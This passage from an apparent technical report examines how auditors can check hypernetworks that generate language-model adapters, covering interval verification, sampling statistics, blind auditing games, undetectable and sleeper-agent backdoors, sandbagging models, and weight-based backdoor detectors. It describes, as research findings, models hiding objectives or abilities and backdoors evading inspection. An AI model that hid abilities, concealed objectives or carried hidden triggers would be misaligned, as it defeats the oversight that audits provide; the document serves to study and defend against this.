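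This may be why the adapters do harm on documents of 16,384 tokens, which have 32 chunks. At 8,192 tokens, they already beat the unadapted model by at most about three percentage points. The auditor can test this explanation by reducing α for long documents. If accuracy recovers, the changes were too large. The position tags are another possible cause, since training never included a ninth chunk. The auditor can test this by giving a short document a high-numbered tag. The two causes have different remedies, and a sample of failed networks would not distinguish them.

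A small change in the right direction can alter a model's behavior a great deal, so a limit on the change's size does not show that it is harmless. But the auditor can calculate a similar limit for a single direction. Suppose earlier research has found a direction v in a layer's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The product of any row of A with v is at most |s| · ‖M‖ times the length of Eᵀv. If Eᵀv is close to zero, no document can make any row of A respond much to v. This limit covers only one matrix, and the information that v carries may reach the rest of the model by another route.

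### Which weights a generator can produce

The Internalizer also cannot change most of its base model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. In this mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through a few of many subnetworks, plus one subnetwork shared by all tokens. The adapters modify only the shared subnetwork in each layer. The attention weights and the other subnetworks stay the same for every document, although their inputs change.

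A generator's output layer limits the weights it can produce for the matrices it modifies. If the generator computes all these weights as Wh + b, and h contains d numbers, every generated network lies in the same affine subspace of at most d dimensions (a flat surface, like a line or a plane, that need not pass through zero). This holds for every condition, including those no one has thought of.

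The restriction can be severe. The generator in *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (Fehr and Torr, 2026) produces tiny networks that transform rows of colored cells, for example by mirroring them. Given three examples of a transformation, it produces 1,204 weights from a vector of eight numbers, with b equal to zero. All its networks therefore lie in a subspace of at most eight dimensions out of 1,204. An auditor could explore this subspace far more thoroughly than the space of possible examples.

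Even if an adapter's factors A and B each lie in a flat subspace, their product BA generally does not. Still, each row of an Internalizer adapter is a combination of 2,048 fixed vectors, the columns of E. If the base model's rows had 4,096 numbers, the adapter's rows could span at most half the dimensions.

An auditor who also knows how large h can be can bound each weight. If h has length at most 1, weight i lies between bᵢ − ‖Wᵢ‖ and bᵢ + ‖Wᵢ‖, where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of row i of W. If each number in h has its own lower and upper limit, the auditor finds the largest possible weight by using the upper limit wherever Wᵢ has a positive entry and the lower limit wherever it has a negative one. Swapping the limits gives the smallest possible weight.

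The result is an interval network, in which every weight is a range instead of a number. If the auditor can prove that the interval network has some property for all weight values within those ranges, then every generated network has that property.

### A flaw that one check finds

Suppose a generator produces networks with a single weight w, and each network computes f(x) = x + w. The generator calculates w from a number h between −1 and 1:

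w = 0.2 − 500 · max(0, h − 0.999)

The networks must satisfy f(0) ≥ 0, so w must not be negative. For nearly all values of h, the second term is zero and w is 0.2. When h exceeds 0.999, w falls steeply, and it becomes negative when h exceeds 0.9994.

If h is equally likely to take any value in its range, the flaw has a prevalence of 0.0006 / 2 = 0.0003. An auditor who samples networks needs 9,985 of them, by the zero-failure formula, for a 95% chance of including a flawed one. An auditor who reads the formula for w sees that w never rises as h rises, so the worst network must be at h = 1. That network has w = −0.3 and fails, so the auditor finds the flaw with one check.

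Unless some condition leads to h = 1, the check at h = 1 doesn't prove that the generator can make a bad network. If the encoder never gives a value above 0.99 for any document, no customer will ever encounter the flaw. Auditors who work with ranges for h will get such false alarms, so for each alarm they have to look for a real condition that produces the flagged value.

Intervals also cause false alarms because they ignore how weights depend on each other. Suppose a generator makes two weights, w₁ = h and w₂ = −h, where h ranges from −1 to 1, and the network computes f(x) = w₁x + w₂x. The output is always zero, but the interval network lets each weight vary independently from −1 to 1. It therefore gives a range of −2 to 2 for f(1), and the auditor cannot prove that f(1) stays below 1. With thousands of dependent weights and many layers, the ranges often become too wide for the auditor to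 prove anything.

The remedy is to split the range of h. For h between 0 and 1, w₁ lies between 0 and 1 and w₂ between −1 and 0, so f(1) lies between −1 and 1. The other half gives the same result, and every further halving also halves the width. In the example with one weight, splitting at the right places settles the question completely:

| Range of h | Range of w | Result | Share of networks |
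|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.999 | 0.2 | all pass | 99.95% |
| 0.999 to 0.9994 | 0 to 0.2 | all pass | 0.02% |
| 0.9994 to 1 | −0.3 to 0 | all fail, except at the boundary | 0.03% |

The last column needs the distribution of h, which the generator's weights don't contain. With it, the auditor gets the exact prevalence without sampling.

Splitting becomes impractical as h gets longer. Halving the range of each number in a vector of eight gives 256 pieces. The Internalizer's vectors have 1,536 numbers, so halving each range once would give more than 10^462 pieces.

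### Proofs about many networks at once

Verifying even one network can be very slow. As *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, proving that a network has a property for every input in a given set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN calculate guaranteed limits for each neuron and often succeed anyway.

For a generator, the weights vary as well as the inputs. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extends the CROWN method to weights that are intervals. One difficulty is that CROWN chooses a neuron's upper or lower bound based on the sign of the weight that follows it, and an interval such as −0.3 to 0.2 has no definite sign. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) avoids part of the problem by fixing the input and letting only the weights vary. It then bounds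 the loss on that input for every network in a set. This comes close to telling an auditor how all of a generator's networks will answer one question.

These methods treat the weights as independent, but a generator computes them all from the same h. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies networks in which one uncertain parameter can appear in several places. This is the simplest form of dependence between weights, though the paper is about faults such as flipped bits in memory.

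An early hybrid of sampling and proof comes from research on privacy. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023) studied whether a classifier's decision about a person would change if any one record had been missing from its training data. Checking this directly would require training and verifying a separate network for each missing record, between 21,001 and 32,562 networks in all.

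Their system, Sphynx, trains only about 7% of these networks. It uses the values each weight takes in them to predict a range that should also cover the untrained networks, then verifies the resulting interval network. (They call this a hyper-network, but it does not generate weights.) To measure its accuracy, they also trained and checked all the networks. Sphynx gave the right verdict in 93% of cases. In 1.1% it wrongly declared that a property held for every network, and in 5.5% it failed to prove a property that did. Checking one case took about a second, compared with several minutes to several hours for the full method.

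Reshef and colleagues needed the prediction step because the smallest and largest values of each weight in the trained networks gave ranges that covered only 55 to 84% of all the networks. The predicted ranges covered 90 to 96% but were typically two to fifteen times as wide as necessary. Simpler verification methods, which are faster but less exact, proved too little with these ranges.

Predicting ranges from a sample can miss rare flaws, just as sampling can. In the example with one weight, a sample of 1,000 networks has a 61% chance of containing only networks with w equal to 0.2. An auditor who relied on ranges from such a sample would mistakenly think they had proved that no network fails. Calculating the ranges from the generator's output layer, when possible, avoids this problem because those ranges cover every network by construction.

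Later work by two of the same researchers avoids the prediction but requires training every network first. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, look for a confidence threshold above which no missing record can change the classifier's decision on any input. A single interval network for all the trained networks gives a threshold that is much too high, so their system, LUCID, groups networks with similar weights and builds an interval network for each group.

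Four tiny networks illustrate this. Treated as one group, they give a threshold of 0.55. The system then groups three similar networks, which gives 0.21, and leaves the fourth by itself, which gives 0.52. None of the first three can exceed 0.21, so the answer must be 0.52, and the system never has to examine those three separately. An auditor could split a generator's networks by ranges of h in the same way, and subdivide only the ranges that might contain the worst network.

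LUCID's thresholds were tight enough to be useful. A system that adds noise only to decisions below the threshold can fully protect each person's record while losing 1.4% of accuracy on average. Established methods that add noise during training lost 12.7%, although they protect any dataset and not just the one at hand.

Both systems handle only small classifiers. The largest networks that Reshef and colleagues verified have 200 hidden neurons, and verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons whose state is uncertain. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, has 9,216 hidden neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer. The networks in the privacy studies were nearly identical because their training data differed by one record, whereas a document generator's networks are supposed to differ. For generated language models, an auditor can calculate limits like those for the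 Internalizer's rows, but currently cannot prove much about what the networks will write.

### Working out what the generator has learned

Interpretability research tries to find the procedure that a network's weights carry out, but little of it deals with weight generators. In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained generators to produce small networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. The training also penalized complexity by an adjustable amount. The researchers then diagrammed each network and worked out what it did.

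The researchers found three procedures for adding up the absolute values of the inputs. The first, which they had expected, uses two hidden neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative values. The second uses the identity |x| = 2 · max(0, −x) + x, so it needs only one neuron per input and one more for the sum of all inputs. The third roughly approximates the answer by adding up the outputs of many neurons with random weights. Changing the simplicity setting could make the same generator switch from one procedure to another.

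An auditor who knows the procedure can predict failures that random tests would miss. For example, the right answer under the third procedure is 16 both for an input of sixteen ones and for an input of one 16 and fifteen zeros. But when random weights multiply sixteen ones, the positive and negative products largely cancel, so the network's answer is several times smaller for the first input than for the second. The training inputs were random numbers from a bell curve, where such lopsided cases hardly ever occur. The network would therefore look moderately accurate when tested on inputs like those it was trained on, but an auditor who knows the formula can construct inputs that make it fail badly.

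Liao and colleagues mostly treated the generator as a black box, but they looked inside it in one experiment. They suspected that some generators had memorized which hidden neuron should serve which input, while others assigned the neurons afresh for each network. To test this, they disabled the encoder, because they believed a memorized assignment had to pass through it. As they had predicted, some generators stopped producing working networks and others did not. The generators that still worked could also make networks for more than 16 inputs, which they had never done in training. An auditor of a document generator could disable a component in the same way to help find out whether a flaw comes from something the generator has memorized.

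These networks had one hidden layer and a known correct answer. Conventional training produced a more accurate network for the same task, but its weights were so disorderly that the researchers could offer only a hypothesis about how it worked. Language model adapters have no complexity penalty to keep their weights orderly, and they modify a base model that nobody fully understands.

An auditor can also look for patterns in the generated weights without working out a procedure. Fehr and Torr trained a linear classifier to identify, from a generated network's weights alone, which of 14 transformations the network carries out. The classifier was always right when the generator had received a label for the transformation, and right 61% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing, when the generator had received only the three examples. Most of its errors were between related transformations.

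The same approach might save an auditor a lot of testing. After testing 1,000 generated adapters, the auditor could train a classifier to tell flawed adapters from sound ones by their weights, then apply it to 100,000 others and test only those it flags. Training the classifier requires enough flawed adapters to learn from, so the method is better suited to finding more cases of a known flaw than to discovering a new one.

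### Searching from a behavior back to a condition

An auditor with access to the generator's weights can calculate which changes to the condition would make the resulting network worse, and so can search for bad networks more efficiently than by trial and error.

The Internalizer's training already includes most of the calculation an auditor would need. After each attempt to reproduce a document, the training program works backward through the adapted model and the adapter to find how each of the generator's weights should change. An auditor would leave those weights fixed and continue one step further back, through the base model's processing of the chunks, to the document. Devine and colleagues did not try this, and no one else appears to have published such a search on a document generator.

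For the brokerage flaw, the search would start with an ordinary document and a question about moving a pension. The auditor generates the adapter, asks the question, and records the probability that the answer recommends the brokerage. The auditor then works backward from that probability to find the direction in which each token's vector would have to move to raise it. Because the document must consist of real tokens, the auditor looks for tokens that lie in roughly that direction, tries the most promising replacements, and keeps any that raise the probability. After many rounds, the auditor either has a document that produces the flaw or can't raise the probability any further.

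Each round takes two passes through the base model, one to process the document and one to answer the question, and a backward pass through both. With a model of 284 billion parameters, this takes a lot of compute. The Internalizer used the same trunk for small models, so an auditor might search with one of those and then try the resulting documents on the large model, though a flaw could depend on the layers specific to each model.

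An auditor can also search over the generator's internal vectors instead of documents. The vectors can change smoothly, so the search doesn't have to replace tokens. Fehr and Torr mention earlier systems that search a learned space of programs or network parameters in this way, but those systems look for a solution to a task, while an auditor would look for a failure. After finding a vector that leads to a failure, the auditor still has to find a document that produces that vector, and such a document may not exist.

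Both kinds of search need a slope to follow, and the example with one weight has almost none. When h is below 0.999, a small change in h does not change w, so the auditor cannot tell which way to move. A search from a random starting point succeeds only if it happens to start above 0.999, which has a probability of one in 2,000. The auditor would need 5,990 starting points for a 95% chance of success, not much better than the 9,985 networks needed with random sampling. Reading the formula took one step because the formula was short. In a real generator, the auditor can look for units that are inactive on all ordinary documents but have large outgoing weights, and start a search from the vectors that activate those units.

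## How far an inspection of the generator can be trusted

If an auditor reads the training recipe, tests the shared block on its own, searches for bad conditions and finds nothing wrong, how reassuring this is depends on the inspection's sensitivity. Sensitivity is the probability that the inspection would have found a flaw if the generator had one.

To estimate how often an inspection succeeds, someone has to repeat it on many generators with known flaws and count how often it finds them. Testing more networks from one generator doesn't improve this estimate. Even an auditor who samples 10,000 networks has only one inspection result for their generator, which is that the inspection either found a flaw or didn't.

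Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with weight generators. Researchers have run similar experiments, which they call auditing games, with ordinary language models. One team trains a model with a hidden flaw, and another team looks for the flaw without knowing what it is.

### Blind audits of language models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. Of the four teams that then investigated it, the three with access to the weights and the training data worked out the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, and only four teams studied this one model, we can't tell how much the weights contributed to the other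 teams' success.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun of the same game with automated agents, which experimenters can restart from scratch as often as they like. An agent with interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both kinds of tool were key to finding it. These percentages may overstate the agents' ability, because their developers also used this game to improve them.

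*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor, an agent built on the small Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 58% with the best of 12 additional tools. That tool, which did not require access to the weights, used another model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

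Tools that read or changed the model's internal activations helped less. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, and on the hardest they lowered it by about four percentage points. One reason was that some tools gave misleading output, which distracted the agent from questions that would have worked.

How the researchers planted the behavior made a bigger difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest models, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22% on the hardest, which had learned it from examples and had gone through the more effective of two kinds of training against confessing. Someone who measured an inspection's sensitivity only on the easiest models would overestimate its sensitivity on the hardest by more than a factor of two.

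Two smaller games also included sound models. In the first, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors received five models, two of which had learned to hide their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly, missing one of the two flawed models and accusing all three sound ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they had classified two of the five correctly. The opposing team had deliberately given the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, that made innocent behavior look suspicious.

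*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with three saboteurs and two sound models. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours, which guessing would achieve about 3% of the time. Although these saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, the agent alone surfaced only one of them. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when averaging and summarizing thousands of transcripts.

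### False alarms

An auditor who flags every generator as flawed will catch every flawed one, so sensitivity means little without the false-alarm rate. AuditBench can't provide that rate because all its models have a planted behavior.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a test on an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, an automated auditor reached the correct conclusion, that the model had no hidden quirk, in only 8% of attempts. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time. A typical false alarm was a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which an auditor could attribute to almost any chatbot.

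Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured both kinds of error. They trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes, then made 24 copies with one large flaw in each. In some copies, a factor that raises a patient's risk lowered the prediction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, using only the model's predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies.

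Because the three runs on a model always agreed, the result amounts to 23 of 24 models. The 95% interval for the sensitivity is therefore 80% to 99%, whereas 72 independent runs would have given 88% to 99%. Likewise, if a second inspector examines the same generator with the same methods and finds nothing, that adds little to what the first one found.

Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the sound models. Many of its reports described real irregularities that were too small to matter, but 15% of all the reports that Liu and Yang could check described something they couldn't find in the model. The lists were still useful, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

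The high success rate probably doesn't apply to unfamiliar flaws. Astra's instructions named the three kinds of problem that Liu and Yang had planted, and a simple program written to look for those kinds found all 24.

### What carries over to weight generators

The models in AuditBench resemble generated networks more than generators. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with an adapter that contains the flaw. The results therefore suggest how well an agent might audit a single suspicious network. A generator outputs matrices, so an auditor can't question it about its goals or have it continue a piece of text. The tools that worked best in AuditBench are only useful on the networks a generator produces.

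The method of searching the training data applies more directly, because document generators learn from text. Some existing interpretability tools may also work. The Internalizer starts from the base model's activations, and researchers already have tools for many base models that break activations into recognizable features. The generator then computes new vectors from those activations, and an auditor would have to build tools for these vectors.

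Unlike these teams, auditors of generators can also generate new networks to test a suspicion. An auditor who suspects that a bank's documents trigger a flaw can generate 100 adapters from those documents and 100 from other documents, and compare the results within minutes.

It's harder to say whether planted flaws are good stand-ins for natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates interpretability tools, treats this as an open question. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are easier to find, because narrow training leaves a small and readable trace. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons could be easier to catch, because it might reveal those reasons while it thinks, or harder, because it might adapt to the auditor's methods.

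### Measuring sensitivity with planted flaws

The same kind of experiment is possible with weight generators. A developer trains, say, 40 generators and plants a flaw in 20 of them. Auditors inspect all 40 in random order, without knowing how many are flawed, and record whether each one has a flaw and, if so, what it is. A referee then compares their answers with the truth under rules everyone agreed on beforehand.

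If the auditors find 12 of the 20 flaws, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. Even finding all 20 would leave an interval of 83% to 100%. If they flag none of the 20 sound generators, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. The zero-failure rule applies to generators as well as networks. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 95%, auditors would have to inspect 59 flawed generators and find the flaw in every one.

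This takes a lot of compute. If each generator took as long to train as Doc-to-LoRA, training 40 of them would take 200 days on eight GPUs. The developer can save most of that time by training one generator and briefly retraining copies of it to give each a different flaw. But those flaws may leave the readable trace that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, and an inspection that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

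Separately trained networks can differ a great deal inside even when they perform equally well. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were always right, but the smallest group of hidden units they found that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An inspection method tuned on one generator could miss the same flaw in another, so it's worth testing the method on at least a few generators trained from scratch.

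Sensitivity can also vary widely between kinds of flaw, which an overall figure doesn't show. Suppose ten of the planted flaws were universal and ten were conditional, and the auditors found all ten universal flaws and two conditional ones. The total is again 12 of 20, but the sensitivity to conditional flaws is 20%, with an interval of 3% to 56%. The overall 60% would therefore mislead an auditor who worries mainly about conditional flaws.

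The developer should plant flaws of different kinds and strengths, and by different routes, such as poisoned training answers or a teacher that makes mistakes. Detecting a very obvious flaw shows little about how sensitive the inspection is. The only flaw that Astra missed in the stroke models was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. Even with varied flaws, the measured sensitivity will apply only to flaws similar to those that someone thought to plant.

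### Flaws that inspection cannot find

Some limits don't depend on the auditor's skill. He and colleagues consider claims about how a network works inside, and ask how many experiments it takes to establish one. The answer depends on the quantity D, which measures how much one experiment, on average, helps to distinguish the real network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. With a 5% risk of error, an auditor who is sure to reach a verdict when the claim is true needs on average at least

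ln(20) / D

experiments, or about 3/D. If D is 0.1, that is 30 experiments. If D is zero, no number of experiments is enough.

D can be zero even for very simple networks. He and colleagues built a network of four units with feedback loops and another without them that gave exactly the same outputs at the moment of measurement. Someone who only sets the input and reads the output at that moment can never tell them apart. Someone who also records one unit inside can reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, or in about four trials by recording all four units. In a related experiment, leaving a single unit unrecorded made some questions unanswerable, however much data the researchers collected. A developer who lets an auditor see only part of a generator may therefore make some flaws impossible to find.

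The researchers also tested language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of 223 claims about which components carry out a task. However, they had specified the tasks and claims in advance, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have such a list.

Besides withholding access, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in a network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by running it. Only someone with a secret key can produce inputs that trigger it. Under the same kind of assumptions, the paper also proves that for certain simple networks, in which part of the network is random and never trained, even auditors who can read the weights and the training data can't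 feasibly tell a backdoored network from one trained honestly.

The second result doesn't cover weight generators or language models, and nobody has shown how to hide a backdoor in one so completely. But it means that full access to the weights doesn't guarantee that an auditor can find every planted flaw. Sampling wouldn't help either, because an ordinary document would almost never contain the trigger by chance. The proofs concern deliberate sabotage. An accidental flaw may also be hard to find, but it has no secret key protecting it. Proofs that cover every network a generator can produce would avoid the problem, but they currently work only for small classifiers.

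Even if a user can't detect a backdoor, they may be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is possible when the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple rule. Suppose the right answer f(x) is a linear function of the input with no constant term. To find f(x), the user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger in x has no effect. The proof doesn't apply to weight generators, because the rule for turning a document into good weights is nothing like a linear function. Rewording each document before giving it to the generator might also destroy a trigger, but nobody has proved that it would.

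Further training is another way to remove a flaw. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full abilities of every model that had been hiding them. The auditors still couldn't reliably tell which models these were, because the same training sometimes improved the other models too. The training worked only when the answer came from the test on which the model was underperforming, so the user has to know roughly where the problem lies.

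Further training doesn't always work, either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that survived standard safety training.

### Sound parts that fail together

An auditor can be right about the generator and the base model separately and still miss a problem that arises when they work together. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found such a problem in SHINE, which turns text into adapters for the language model Qwen3-8B, in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*.

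Each question required two facts. For example, answering where a company's founder was born requires knowing who the founder is and where that person was born. Each fact was already in the base model, stated in the prompt, or written into the adapter by the generator.

A network that has been given only one birthplace can sometimes answer such a question by naming that place, without identifying the founder. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a second set of facts of the same kind, about another company and founder. The table gives the share of correct answers in both versions.

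| Source of the first fact | Source of the second fact | One set of facts | Two sets of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80% | 81% |
| Prompt | Base model | 83% | 63% |
| Base model | Adapter | 3% | 1% |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.3% | 1% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55% | 15% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96% | 2% |

The base model can combine two facts when neither comes from the adapter. The generator had also put something useful into the adapter. When the adapter held the first fact and the base model held the second, the network answered with the adapter's fact 97% of the time, although the question asked for the second. With two sets of facts, it gave one founder or the other almost at random. This suggests that the adapter made the network produce a founder's name when asked about a founder, but did not reliably tie the name to the right company.

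An auditor who checked that the base model reasons well and that the adapter contains the document's facts might approve both. Running a few generated networks would reveal the failure almost immediately, because nearly every suitable question triggers it. The auditor must choose the questions carefully, because the simpler test, with the first fact in the adapter and the second in the prompt, would have given a score of 96%.

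The network's behavior also depends on the user's prompt. When the base model, the adapter and the prompt each supplied a different answer, the network gave the prompt's answer 57% of the time and the adapter's 27%. These shares hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues swapped the facts in the prompt and the adapter. An auditor therefore needs to test generated networks with the kinds of prompt that customers will use, including prompts that contradict the document. The study covered only one generator and short factual questions, so other generators may combine facts better.

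### Screening the weights of every adapter

The auditor can also check the weights of every adapter automatically, without running any of them. This is a middle option between inspecting the generator and testing a sample of its networks.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) developed such a check for adapters shared online. An adapter's update BA is a sum of simple changes, each with a strength called a singular value. The strongest change makes up 80% of the total in an update with strengths of 8, 1 and 1, but only 40% in one with strengths of 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor that links one trigger to one reply is a simple rule, so the researchers expected it to produce concentrated updates like the first.

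The researchers calculated five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest strength, its share of the total, how evenly the strengths were spread, the overall size of the update, and how far a few extreme weights dominated it. This gave 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three base models, they trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled adapters. Each classifier then correctly sorted all 100 test adapters, half of them sound and half backdoored.

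A perfect score on 50 sound adapters is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%. For a service that produces 400,000 adapters a day, that could mean as many as 23,000 false alarms a day. Testing each flagged adapter for ten minutes would then take 160 GPU-days, compared with nearly 2,800 for testing all 400,000. So the check could save a lot of work even at a 5.8% false-alarm rate, provided it still catches the flawed adapters.

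The test did not show that the check would catch unfamiliar backdoors. The backdoored test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the check.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested how well a similar check transfers between models. On a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single statistic of the weights separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that it ranks a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one) of 1.00. On a model of the same family with 7 billion parameters, the AUC fell to 0.65, little better than chance. There, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the backdoor did.

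The threshold that worked at rank 16 also failed when the adapter's rank changed, missing every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. Lelle also developed a check that runs each adapter on a set of test phrases, and its threshold did carry over to the larger model. But this check missed roughly one in seven backdoored adapters when the phrases had nothing in common with the trigger.

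An auditor checking generated adapters would need a separate threshold for each rank, because the rank of Doc-to-LoRA's adapters grows with the document's length. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute their 20 statistics from the attention matrices, which the Internalizer doesn't change, so the auditor would have to compute them from other matrices. Differences between documents could also hide a flaw, as differences between training runs did in Lelle's larger model.

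The reliability of an inspection also depends on the kind of flaw. If every adapter has the flaw, comparing adapters from the same generator won't reveal anything unusual, so the auditor needs adapters from a sound generator for comparison. Many accidental flaws probably don't look like backdoors. For example, when Doc-to-LoRA's networks keep giving the base model's old answer, the cause seems to be an adapter that is too weak, and there is no reason to expect a detector trained on backdoors to flag that.

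To train a detector for flawed adapters, an auditor can plant a conditional flaw in a generator and produce thousands of flawed adapters and thousands of sound ones from it in an hour. But the flawed adapters all contain the same flaw. To find out whether the detector recognizes new flaws, the auditor has to plant several different ones, train the detector on some of them and test it on the rest.

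## Combining the two audits and deciding whether to accept the generator

An auditor who can both inspect a generator and sample its networks must split a limited budget between the two. The best split depends on which flaws worry the auditor most. Comparing the sampled networks uses little more of the budget.

| Flaw | Random sampling | Comparison between networks | Inspection of the generator |
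|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and visible | Best: one network and a few questions reveal it | Weak: all the networks fail alike, so none stands out | Slower than testing, but can explain the cause |
| Universal, with a rare trigger | Weak: takes about 3/r questions | Weak: the networks agree until a question triggers the flaw | Best chance: the cause affects every network and may lie in a shared component |
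| Conditional, in a known stratum | Strong if the auditor samples that stratum separately | Useful: shows whether the stratum differs from the others | Useful: gaps in the training data suggest which strata to test |
| Conditional, in an unknown stratum | Weak if the stratum is rare: few or no flawed networks enter the sample | Useful after several failures: sorting them may reveal what their conditions share | Uncertain: a search may find the conditions or get stuck |
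| Copying or shared errors | Weak: each network can pass by itself | Best: the overlap shows only between networks | Useful: can show that the generator ignores part of the condition |
| Interaction with the base model | Strong if the questions need both the adapter and the base model | Useful: the base model with the document in its prompt serves as a reference | Weak if the auditor studies the generator alone |

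### One decision by Bayes' rule

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a generator has a universal flaw that shows on one question in a million. If the flaw exists, a service that issued 400,000 adapters a day, each answering 20 questions, would give about eight bad answers a day because of it.

Bayes' rule tells the auditor how much a clean result should lower the 5%. If a sound generator always gives a clean result, then

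odds of a flaw afterwards = odds before × probability that the audit misses the flaw

Before either audit, the odds that the generator has the flaw are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. A run of 100,000 random questions misses the flaw with probability 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.905, so finding nothing barely changes the odds. An inspection with an assumed sensitivity of 60% misses the flaw with probability 0.4, so a clean inspection is much stronger evidence that the flaw is absent. If both audits find nothing and they miss flaws independently, the auditor multiplies the original odds by 0.905 and 0.4.

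| Clean evidence | Probability of a flaw, r = one in a million | Probability of a flaw, r = one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 100,000 questions | 4.5% | Practically zero |
| Inspection | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 1.9% | Practically zero |

If the trigger rate is one in 1,000, testing is enough and the inspection is unnecessary. Asking 916 questions with clean results, which takes 15 minutes at one second each, provides as much evidence as the whole inspection. If the trigger rate is one in a million, matching the inspection would take about 916,000 questions and 10.6 GPU-days.

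Whether 1.9% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to accept a flawed generator than to refuse a sound one. If it is 100 times as bad, the auditor should accept only when the odds of a flaw are below 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%, so the auditor should not accept this generator yet. Another 644,000 clean questions, or about 7.5 GPU-days, would bring the probability down to that limit. Without the inspection, the auditor would need 1.66 million questions in all.

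The answer also depends on the prior probability and the sensitivity of the inspection, which are both hard to know. The prior is uncertain because nobody has a long record of audited generators. If it is 20% instead of 5%, the same clean results leave a probability of 8.3%. If the sensitivity estimate comes from an experiment in which auditors found 12 of 20 planted flaws, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which would put the final probability anywhere from 3.0% to 0.9%. The generator would need more testing at 3.0% but would be just good enough to accept at 0.9%.

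If the inspection also flags 10% of sound generators, a flag raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to only 24%. Rather than reject the generator on the flag alone, the auditor should try to build a network and a question that demonstrate the suspected flaw, because a reproducible bad answer is stronger evidence than the inspector's opinion.

### When both audits miss the same flaws

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that a flaw the inspector misses is no harder to catch by testing than any other. In the one-in-a-million example, the assumption hardly matters because the tests add so little. Even if the tests could catch only flaws that the inspection also catches, the probability would be 2.1% instead of 1.9%.

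The assumption matters more when the auditor doesn't know the trigger rate. Suppose half of all universal flaws show on one question in 1,000, and the inspection finds 90% of these. The other half show on one question in a million, and the inspection finds 30% of them. Overall, the inspection finds 60% of the flaws, as before, and 100,000 random questions miss about 45%. An auditor who multiplies the overall figures gets a probability of 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 that both audits miss a flaw, which lowers the 5% to 0.9%.

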